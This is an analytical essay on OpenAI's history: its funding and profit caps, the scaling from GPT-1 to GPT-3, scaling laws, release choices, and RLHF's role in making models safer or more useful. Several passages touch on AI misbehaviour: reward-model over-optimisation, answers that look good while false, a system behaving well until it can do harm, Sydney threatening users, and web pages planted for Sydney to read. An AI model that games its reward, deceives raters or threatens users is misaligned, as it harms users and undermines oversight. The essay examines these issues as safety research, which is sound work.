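The draft plainly made the necessity argument, saying that OpenAI hadn't "been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit", meaning many billions. The published announcement replaced this with the claim that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. It also dropped a line saying that OpenAI was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing", and OpenAI's next big deal included licensing.

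### Microsoft's first investment

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft (2019) described an exclusive computing partnership to build AI supercomputers on Azure, its cloud service. Brockman, writing for OpenAI (2019), said that building a product was the obvious way to pay for compute but "would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so some of its investment was likely to come back as payments for computing.

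Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that across all three deals Microsoft got OpenAI's know-how and an exclusive licence to its technology, and could make money from cloud payments, a share of profits and a return on its equity (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). OpenAI kept the right to sell its technology itself. Quartz (2026) reported that Nadella was proud Microsoft had backed OpenAI when other potential investors had declined. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right that others had declined, OpenAI wasn't in a strong position to refuse exclusivity.

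### The sums compared

The figures below come from different people with different purposes, and those for compute are plans rather than actual spending.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged at the launch, December 2015 | $1 billion |
| Received in donations, 2016 to 2020 | About $133 million |
| Given by Musk | $38 million by his own testimony; under $45 million according to OpenAI |
| Raised from donors in 2018 | Just under $50 million, against a target of $100 million |
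| Planned for graphics processors, July 2017 | Up to $12 million to buy, $5–6 million to run for a year |
| Needed for 2018, by Brockman's estimate | At most $150 million |
| Needed in hardware for AGI, by Sutskever's estimate | Less than $10 billion |
| Needed to compete with Google, by Musk's estimate | Billions a year |
| Invested by Microsoft in 2019 | $1 billion |

Donors gave about 13% of what they had pledged. The full amount would have funded OpenAI for more than six years at Brockman's upper estimate of its costs for 2018. The pledge had no timetable, but Musk had privately promised to cover any shortfall. In 2023 he claimed to have given $100 million. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on the real figure, he answered that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas. It is awkward for him to argue that OpenAI should have stayed a charity when he withheld most of the money that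 might have allowed it to.

### Whether the alternatives could have worked

OpenAI tried philanthropy on a larger scale in 2018 and raised half of what it wanted. The donors included Hoffman's foundation, Dustin Moskovitz's Good Ventures, the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and Amazon's cloud business, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. This was a poor test of what philanthropy could raise, because the best-known donor had just left and Altman was already talking to companies about investing, which gave potential donors a reason to wait for shares.

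Some larger gifts may have been available. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. Altman told Zilis that Karnofsky was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit and had possibly offered substantially more if OpenAI stayed a charity. Altman mentioned $100 million, more than three times Open Philanthropy's existing grant. The offer wasn't firm and the account of it is third-hand, but $100 million would have covered most of a year's spending at Brockman's estimate.

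At the trial Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that Stanford had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he didn't believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Neither comparison is very good, because Stanford has generations of rich graduates to ask, and $200 billion is roughly what the charity's shares are now worth, not what OpenAI needed to raise. A fairer figure is the $3 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019 and 2021. A very successful charity might conceivably have raised that, but it's hard to see donors adding another $10 billion in 2023.

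The need for money was also less urgent than the story of a charity running out of it suggests. OpenAI was short of cash when Musk stopped his quarterly gifts, but in December 2018 Altman told him that it had enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth". Some of this money may have come from the first investors, whom Altman had been courting since the spring, so his statement doesn't prove that donations were sufficient. It does suggest that OpenAI sought Microsoft's billion to grow rather than to survive.

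Government funding got less attention. Brockman's plan of July 2017 ended with a government project, but the published emails don't show whether he or anyone else asked a government for money. Sutskever compared AI research to particle physics, in which progress depends on a big enough accelerator. Governments pay for most large accelerators, so the comparison makes public funding seem more plausible. But a government would probably have been slow to decide, and would have wanted a say in how OpenAI used the results.

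Donations of around $50 million a year would clearly have supported a smaller but respectable laboratory, especially one working on safety or policy. Karpathy gave a good reason not to run a small laboratory that published advances in capabilities. Google could copy them and apply them at a much larger scale, so OpenAI might be "making things worse" by helping it for free. That argument is much weaker against publishing safety research, which OpenAI would presumably have wanted Google to copy. OpenAI rejected the smaller programme for the reason given in its Charter.

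Joining a large company would have solved the money problem, as DeepMind's sale to Google had shown. Laboratories whose parents owned cloud businesses didn't have to pay market rates for computing. But OpenAI would have had to give up control. Sutskever and Brockman had just refused to put AGI in Musk's hands, and a merger with Tesla would have come close to doing that. OpenAI got some of the advantages of a rich parent from Microsoft while keeping its own board.

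A charity could therefore probably have paid for OpenAI's research in 2018, and perhaps for a few years afterwards, but almost certainly not for everything OpenAI went on to build. The case for needing investors is good only if OpenAI had to stay at the frontier.

### Whether OpenAI needed these terms

Even if OpenAI needed investors, it may not have had to offer them up to 100 times their money. A year earlier, large companies had seemed willing to accept a cap of 50 times. The difference could matter to an ordinary investor. For someone who saw a 2% chance of reaching the cap and otherwise expected to lose everything, a cap of 100 would give an expected return of twice the investment, while a cap of 50 would only let them break even. But Altman told Musk in March 2019 that the first investors understood they "should never expect a profit". Investors who had really accepted that might have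 accepted a lower cap too.

Later investors had lower caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a LessWrong post, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft memo from January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, about seven times the investment. These lower multiples fit OpenAI's explanation that the first investors got more because they took more risk. But under a footnote in the memo, the $92 billion would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. The 2025 restructuring removed Microsoft's cap.

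The terms for staff are harder to judge. Matching competitors' pay in cash would have been very expensive. An extra $500,000 a year for each of OpenAI's roughly 100 employees would have used up all the donations it received in 2018. Shares in a capped-profit company required no cash up front. But OpenAI had already offered staff an alternative, stock in Y Combinator's start-ups or in SpaceX. Musk's departure made SpaceX stock an unlikely option, and the Y Combinator shares may not have been enough to compete with Google.

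None of this required giving founders stakes as large as the ones that followed. Altman ran the company without direct equity, though he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator. In 2017 Brockman had wondered what would take him to $1 billion, and his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. In Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Molo asks him why he hadn't donated most of it to the charity.

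## Who chose to scale up language models, and would others have done so?

In 2018 OpenAI trained the language model GPT-1 on eight graphics processors in about a month. Two years later it presented GPT-3, which it had trained on about 10,000. A handful of people pushed for that increase, some because they were worried about AI. How much difference they made depends on how soon Google or DeepMind would have done the same.

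### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

Alec Radford began working on language models while most of OpenAI was busy with games and robots. A language model predicts the next piece of a text. In April 2017 Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever described one they had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single unit in the network that tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. The network had apparently learned something about meaning just by predicting text.

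That June, Google researchers published the transformer, which made it practical to train on long passages with many chips at once. Radford and Sutskever used it for GPT-1 a year later, and Ngo's *What just happened?* describes the model as mainly their project. GPT-1 had 12 layers, according to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and a little over 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who wanted to use it for a new task still had to train it again on labelled examples.

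Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, then pushed for much larger models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion and learned from 570 gigabytes, but otherwise worked in much the same way, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Ngo writes that Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips.

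Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, list the sizes of the models that came before it:

| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 0.1 billion |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 0.3 billion |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8 billion |
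| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

Other companies were also enlarging their models. But Google and Microsoft had each raised the record for model size by only about half before OpenAI multiplied it by ten.

Training a model like this takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. If 10,000 chips each performed 30 trillion operations a second, training would take about 12 days.

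*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report by Ben Cottier, estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that all the computing for the project, including failed attempts, cost $49 million. The true total could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. The $49 million estimate is about what OpenAI raised from donors in the whole of 2018.

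### The reasons people gave

Brown and colleagues gave technical reasons for building GPT-3. Researchers usually trained a general model and then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Collecting the examples was slow, and a fine-tuned model could score well by exploiting quirks in its narrow training data, which made it look more capable than it was.

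People can often do a task after seeing only an instruction or a couple of examples, and the team wanted a model that could do the same. In "few-shot" use, someone puts a few worked examples in the model's input and the model continues the text, with no further training. GPT-2 had done poorly without fine-tuning, scoring only 4% on one set of factual questions. The team suspected that larger models would do better, so they trained eight, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and compared them.

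On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit in its input. The last score equalled or beat those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. On most tasks, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did. Brown and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

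Amodei also had a safety reason. In 2019 he told Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model that people could correct and talk to, one capable of "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences" (quoted by Ngo from Hao's book). Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted to study methods in which people correct a model's answers or judge a debate between two models. He recalled struggling to get language models to follow instructions until the team decided, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger."

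The argument is reasonable, because it's hard to learn much about supervising a conversation from a model that can barely hold one. But it supports having access to a strong model, which doesn't require building the strongest one in the world. Safety researchers could have waited for another company's model, though they would have lost time and might not have been allowed to use it.

Ngo also understands that Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Amodei also expected scaling to work. Around 2018 he wrote a long document, never released, arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that AI would keep improving mainly through training with more computing power. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes Amodei as wanting to speed up AI development while holding back its adoption. On that view it made sense to build GPT-3 quickly and release it cautiously. The weakness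 of this approach is that competitors can learn from a model even when hardly anyone is using it.

OpenAI would probably have scaled up language models without Amodei, though perhaps more slowly. Since 2017, Sutskever had attributed 95% of progress to big, fast experiments, and he and Radford had already built GPT-1. Amodei's safety argument may have mattered mainly because it gave people who feared AI a reason to help, or at least not to object.

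Paul Christiano seems to have opposed scaling up language models, although Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* of "the aggressive scaling favored by Amodei, Irving, and Christiano", which he calls the starting gun for an AI race. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI while Irving backed it.

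The GPT-3 paper lists neither Christiano nor Irving as an author. That fits Christiano's account but doesn't prove much, since Irving was in favour and isn't listed either. Mallaby may have grouped the three together because Christiano later argued that anyone who slows scaling down should expect it to go faster afterwards, starting from a lower level of spending. But Christiano could have opposed the decision and later concluded that it did less harm than he feared. Although he is defending his own record, he knows what he thought at the time, whereas Mallaby was summarising three people's views in a phrase. Christiano's version is the better one unless a document from 2018 or 2019 contradicts it.

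### The scaling laws

In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that language models improve predictably with size. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish of OpenAI led the research, and Amodei guided it throughout.

They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When there was plenty of data, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

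L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³

Each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a cut of about 5%. GPT-3 was about 117 times as large as GPT-2. Since 117^−0.076 is about 0.70, the formula predicts that the loss would fall by about 30%, from 2.30 to 1.60.

A loss of L means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−L. Making the model more than a hundred times larger was therefore predicted to raise that probability from about 10% to about 20%.

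Building GPT-3 was a well-informed bet. The formula predicts loss, and the link between loss and useful abilities was known only from experience, so nobody could have worked out from the formula that GPT-3 would translate or do arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues had also tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and they knew that the trend had to flatten eventually. Brown and colleagues thought it "plausible" that learning from examples would improve with scale too, and they built GPT-3 partly to find out.

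The finding most useful to competitors may have been that a model's shape mattered little. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected its loss. They could also predict the results of large training runs from small ones. A company with enough chips could therefore expect steady improvement without inventing a cleverer design, and could estimate in advance how large the improvement would be.

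"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" made one important mistake in advising developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models and only a little on more data. It recommended increasing parameters in proportion to C^0.73 and data in proportion to C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which outperformed a model four times its size.

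OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. Rethink Priorities estimates that at Chinchilla's ratio, a model as good as GPT-3 would have needed about a third of the compute. So for two years the leading companies built models that were too big for the amount of text they used. The error probably deterred some smaller developers, because it made a model like GPT-3 look about three times as expensive as it had to be.

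### What OpenAI released and why

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 but did not release the model. From June 2020, customers could send text to it through a paid interface and get text back. OpenAI gave three sensible reasons for this, one of them commercial. It said that the income would pay for research, that most people couldn't run so large a model anyway, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it.

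OpenAI had also held the GPT-3 paper back. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) cites interviews by the researcher Toby Shevlane, in which a senior member of OpenAI said that the model had existed for a long time before the paper came out. The person described the delay as something the company could do about the risks of AGI, then added, "But it's months, it doesn't really count." Waiting was also nerve-racking, because another laboratory might publish first. Cottier thinks the paper could have been ready four months earlier. OpenAI's researchers deliberately wrote it to avoid hype.

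The scaling-laws paper had a similar history, with publication delayed by about six months, according to the readers who persuaded Ngo to retract his charge against Amodei. Ngo still didn't understand how a paper could be published against the team leader's wishes, and suspected that the story of Amodei opposing publication was too kind to Amodei. Ngo may be right, since the story came from one unnamed person. The delay is easier to believe, given what OpenAI did with GPT-3. If it lasted six months, the main results existed by about July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI.

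OpenAI's decision to withhold the GPT-3 model in 2020 protected much better against misuse than against other companies building similar models. Spammers and propagandists couldn't afford to train their own GPT-3, so withholding it was useful. Google could afford to, but it needed to know that scaling worked, and OpenAI published that. Shevlane found that some researchers who worried about AI considered the paper, rather than the model, the really risky release. The paid interface also did a lot to spread the news. According to Cottier, excitement about GPT-3 took off only when people with access began posting demonstrations on Twitter.

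When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the chips, the training data and the training method. The company cited competition and safety, and Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being. In 2016 he had told Musk that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, because someone unscrupulous might copy its work. OpenAI did become less open, but largely because of competition. Secrecy about methods would have slowed the race more in 2020, before Google and DeepMind had started training models on GPT-3's scale.

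### Google and DeepMind

Google had most of what it needed to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and the success of their BERT model set off what *Multimodal Deep Learning* calls a "gold rush" towards larger language models. In 2017, Google researchers trained "sparse" language models with up to 137 billion parameters. A sparse model uses only a small part of its network for each word, so it takes much less computation to run than its size suggests. This is why Brown and colleagues claimed a size record for GPT-3 only among non-sparse models.

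Google also had the chips. According to figures Cottier took from the research group Epoch, Google used about 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train Meena, a chatbot it announced in January 2020, or about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Google was already willing to spend heavily on training a single language model, but Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, and Google hadn't yet chosen to make a model nearly as large as GPT-3. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind had the money, data and engineers, and lacked only the insight that larger models would be so useful and the gains so predictable.

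DeepMind had ignored language models for different reasons. Its most senior researchers, especially Hassabis and David Silver, had firm ideas about which scientific insights would lead to AGI, and they didn't expect to get there by making a text predictor bigger. Hassabis thought language had limited value unless it was connected to experience of the world. Ngo, who worked there from 2018 to 2020, remembers a secretive group that Legg set up to pursue AGI. Some colleagues nicknamed it the "danger team". It trained AIs to control characters in simulated worlds. For a while it was building a huge one called Gaia, in which agents would hunt and eat each other and so repeat some of the steps by which animals evolved intelligence. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

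A few people at DeepMind disagreed. In 2019 Jan Leike gave the safety team a talk arguing that AGI might be only about six years away, for reasons similar to Amodei's. Ngo recalls that hardly anyone at the company except Legg was sympathetic. (Leike was right that progress would be fast, though he expected AGI sooner than it has come.)

Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. According to the passage of Mallaby's book that Ngo quotes, Irving knew that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't openly tell his new colleagues this, but he told them they needed to do better. He also reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI. "Language Is Enough" argued that people's writing captures much of what they have learned from their extensive experience of the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language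 model. DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter model for 920 hours that November and December.

People at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to earn rewards. If so, speeding up language models might be good for safety. Ngo suspects this was a rationalisation, because the same researchers soon applied reinforcement learning to language models. That is less inconsistent than he suggests, since a little reinforcement learning at the end of training may be much less dangerous than building a whole agent that way. But the argument made it easier to do something that was also exciting and good for DeepMind's competitive position.

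Irving told Cottier that the Gopher team had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived at DeepMind, to use them in alignment research, and that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". So DeepMind would probably have built something like Gopher even if OpenAI had never published GPT-3. It's much less clear that DeepMind would have done so in 2020 if OpenAI hadn't existed, because Irving had learned at OpenAI what large language models could do.

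### How far ahead OpenAI was

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model, seven months later. But OpenAI had finished GPT-3 well before publishing it. Cottier's best guess is October 2019, which would put OpenAI 14 months ahead of DeepMind. For that to be right, Microsoft would have had to supply a very large cluster within three months of its July 2019 investment, so the real date may be later. OpenAI's lead seems to have been between seven and 14 months.

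OpenAI's lead looked longer to outsiders because DeepMind didn't publish its Gopher paper until December 2021, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thinks DeepMind could have published nine months sooner but waited, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. In May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to deliberately copy GPT-3.

The lead doesn't tell us how long the world would have waited for such a model without OpenAI. Cottier tried to estimate when people should have expected GPT-3, given how quickly developers were increasing their use of compute. He combined three estimates of how early it was:

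- Compared with the trend for typical AI systems, it came about 25 months early. He gave this a weight of 30%, because GPT-3 was never going to be a typical system.
- Allowing for the fact that some models always use far more compute than average, it came about two months early. He gave this a weight of 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large language models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year sooner. He gave this a weight of 20%.

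The weighted average is 11 months, and Cottier's 90% range runs from five to 17. The estimates behind it differ widely. If GPT-3 was only two months early, OpenAI hardly changed anything, but a lead of 25 months would be a big change in such a young field. Cottier separately guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work by six months, with a range of one to 18.

Model sizes suggest something similar. The record size rose from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion a year later, an elevenfold increase. Another year of growth at that rate would have produced a model slightly larger than GPT-3 by February 2021, nine months after OpenAI's paper.

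All these estimates are flawed because OpenAI had already influenced the trend. Nvidia based Megatron-LM closely on GPT-2, and Microsoft was OpenAI's partner by the time it announced Turing-NLG. Without GPT-1 and GPT-2, as well as GPT-3, progress would probably have been slower. Google is the best guide to what would have happened because it had its own line of research, although its researchers had also read OpenAI's papers. It announced LaMDA, a language model with 137 billion parameters, in May 2021, a year after GPT-3.

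A reasonable guess is that OpenAI brought large language models forward by about a year, and perhaps by two if GPT-1 and GPT-2 count. A much larger figure is hard to justify because the cost was falling so fast. Rethink Priorities puts Meta's final training run for OPT-175B at $1.7 million, a seventh of the figure for GPT-3, and Meta's core team had 11 people where OpenAI's had 25. Much of the saving came from better chips, which Nvidia would have sold to anyone. This counts against Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have started the race to build enormous models. It also gives the overhang argument some support, since many more companies can afford to build a model when it costs a seventh as much two years later.

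If the attempt to scale up language models had come any later, someone else would almost certainly have tried first. The researcher Cottier consulted said that several groups were training larger models every few months and getting better results, though it wasn't yet obvious to everyone that size was the main reason.

It is harder to guess what others would have done with the results. Google announced Meena and LaMDA but didn't open either to the general public at the time. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept one of the first models as capable as GPT-3 internal for a year or more, with very few people outside the company knowing how good it was.

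## Did alignment research make the models safer or mainly more useful?

GPT-3 wrote fluently, but it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because it had only learned to continue documents. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed the main method for turning such a model into an assistant. The method also made the model much easier to sell, and the people who worked on it still disagree about whether it helped with safety.

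### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of outputs from a model and choosing the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each output a score r, and the predicted chance that a person will prefer output A to output B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

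If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

The original model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People don't have to judge each new output, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a lot of training.

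The reward model only imitates the raters, and a model that trains against it for long enough learns to exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If π is the probability that the model now gives to an output, and π₀ is the probability it gave before, training tries to maximise:

r − β log(π / π₀)

The developer chooses β. At β = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses about 0.46 points, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the answer at least that much higher than the alternatives.

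In RLHF, raters can reward only what looks good to them. The method is commercially valuable because customers also want answers that look good. Its main weakness as a safety technique is that an answer can look good while being false or concealing something. Christiano knew this before he joined OpenAI. He expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and because a capable system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to get the method working so that other researchers would take an interest in fixing it.

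### From a backflip to InstructGPT

Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. At OpenAI, he first planned to test the idea with feedback from a computer program. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing.

OpenAI researchers worked with colleagues at DeepMind, including Jan Leike and Shane Legg, on simple video games and simulated robots. In the best-known experiment, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which most people can recognise but would find hard to define in a formula. The robot learned from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips.

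Applying RLHF to language took longer. Christiano and Radford built a prototype in mid-2017, but it wasn't promising enough to scale up. Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate between AIs. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team used RLHF to train models to summarise text.

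The team also found that when it trained a summariser harder against the reward model, people liked the summaries less after a certain point, even though the predicted scores kept rising. According to a reader of *What just happened?*, Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of this kind of work, was happy that the team had realised the method "breaks down if you load it too much" and had measured how much. This was a clear contribution to safety, because the team had found out how the method fails before many people relied on it. It also helped anyone making a product decide when to stop training.

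According to Christiano, the summarisation work made RLHF look ready to use in products. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe ended up leading that effort. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over the alignment team.

Lowe's group produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning.

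Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For these raters, a comparatively small amount of extra training made up for a size difference similar to that between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### WebGPT and ChatGPT

ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, was working on it in 2021. He had co-written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, but his main field was reinforcement learning. He had led the development of PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for the last stage of RLHF.

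Ngo remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. The argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. Someone on the reinforcement-learning team recalls telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good reason. The objection seems right, because a model that looks things up may be more accurate but can still mislead people.

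ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code and combined it with ideas from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already used RLHF and a question-and-answer format, and ChatGPT dropped the browsing, which was unreliable. Ngo can't remember what safety argument, if any, the team gave for launching ChatGPT. He assumes they thought someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't.

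### Sparrow and Anthropic's first assistants

The most likely "someone else" was another group of people worried about AI. At DeepMind, Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot the company described in 2022. Raters chose between its answers and judged whether it had broken particular rules. In its paper, DeepMind presented the work as a way to improve the alignment of dialogue agents. The work later proved important for Google's Gemini models. Hassabis had expected it to fail because the method seemed too easy. Ngo quotes him as concluding afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

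In its first paper, "A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment" (2021), Anthropic set out to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The company argued that researchers had once had a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no capable general-purpose AIs to study, but that large language models had removed this excuse.

Ngo objects that Anthropic invented an assistant, the predecessor of Claude, so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing assistant better behaved. He calls this "ironic to the point of absurdity". His criticism is fair as applied to "helpful", which is close to what any company wants from a product. But it is hard to study whether an assistant lies to its users without having one.

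In a later paper, Anthropic used RLHF to make its assistant helpful and harmless. Ngo complains that the paper's main examples of harm were matters of political correctness, such as gender bias or calling mentally ill people "crazy". He thinks much of this work protected companies' reputations and imposed an ideology under the name of safety. At OpenAI, some of the earliest work of this kind was meant to stop people using its models to write pornography.

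One reader wondered whether refusing to write pornography was natural practice for refusing to explain how to make a biological weapon. Both require the model to recognise a request it should refuse and resist attempts to get round the refusal. But neither kind of refusal shows how a model will behave when pursuing a goal of its own.

### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

Christiano defended his work in 2023, a couple of months after ChatGPT's launch. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that companies could get nearly the same result from supervised learning, in which a model imitates good answers. He guessed that everything he had done on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

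Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, was baffled because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano replied that OpenAI had improved the underlying model a good deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

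The best direct comparison at the time was between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had trained only the newer one with RLHF, and Christiano had seen tests suggesting that the difference was real but modest. But OpenAI might have changed other things between the two. It had also trained the older model on outputs that people had rated highly, so both models had learned from human feedback. The comparison can therefore show what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, but not what would have happened without human ratings.

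Another commenter suggested that RLHF helped more with avoiding bad answers than with giving good ones. Avoiding bad answers could matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, even if average quality hardly changed.

Ngo uses the InstructGPT result against Christiano, since it seems to show RLHF making up for a hundredfold difference in size. He adds in brackets that the larger model had also had supervised fine-tuning. That would make the result very damaging to Christiano's case, but it looks like a mistake. OpenAI's sentence refers only to "a 175B GPT-3 model", and the InstructGPT paper treats plain GPT-3 and the fine-tuned version as separate models. The result therefore shows that supervised learning and RLHF together were worth a great deal, but not how much of the gain came from RLHF.

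Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, cautioned that the small model was probably "overfit", because OpenAI had trained it to please the people who then judged it. Ngo thinks this is plausible but doesn't change much. OpenAI partly addressed the problem by also collecting ratings from contractors who had supplied no training data, and their preferences were similar. But they were doing the same kind of rating, so their ratings are little evidence of what experts would have thought of the answers, or of whether a small model could match GPT-3's knowledge.

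In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known by its code name, Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka treated this as a natural experiment, believing that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and ended up with a product it couldn't sell. Ngo states as fact that Sydney had no RLHF training. But Habryka was relying on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen, who also thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, neither trained with RLHF, did not. Users were also planting web pages for Sydney to find, a problem ChatGPT didn't have. Sydney is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, though it shows that a capable model with poor training could embarrass a large company.

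Christiano probably underestimated RLHF. Hassabis had strong reason to notice if supervised learning was good enough, and he thought it wasn't. But Christiano was right that easy public access mattered a great deal, and alignment research did not require OpenAI to provide it.

### The cost in money and time

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed at least half of that to RLHF. Christiano thought the figure was absurd until Habryka explained that he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023. ChatGPT's effect was then equivalent to adding 2% to 5% to that total, which Christiano could accept. Another reader thought the big companies would spend about $50 billion that year, which would make the $10 billion a fifth of the total.

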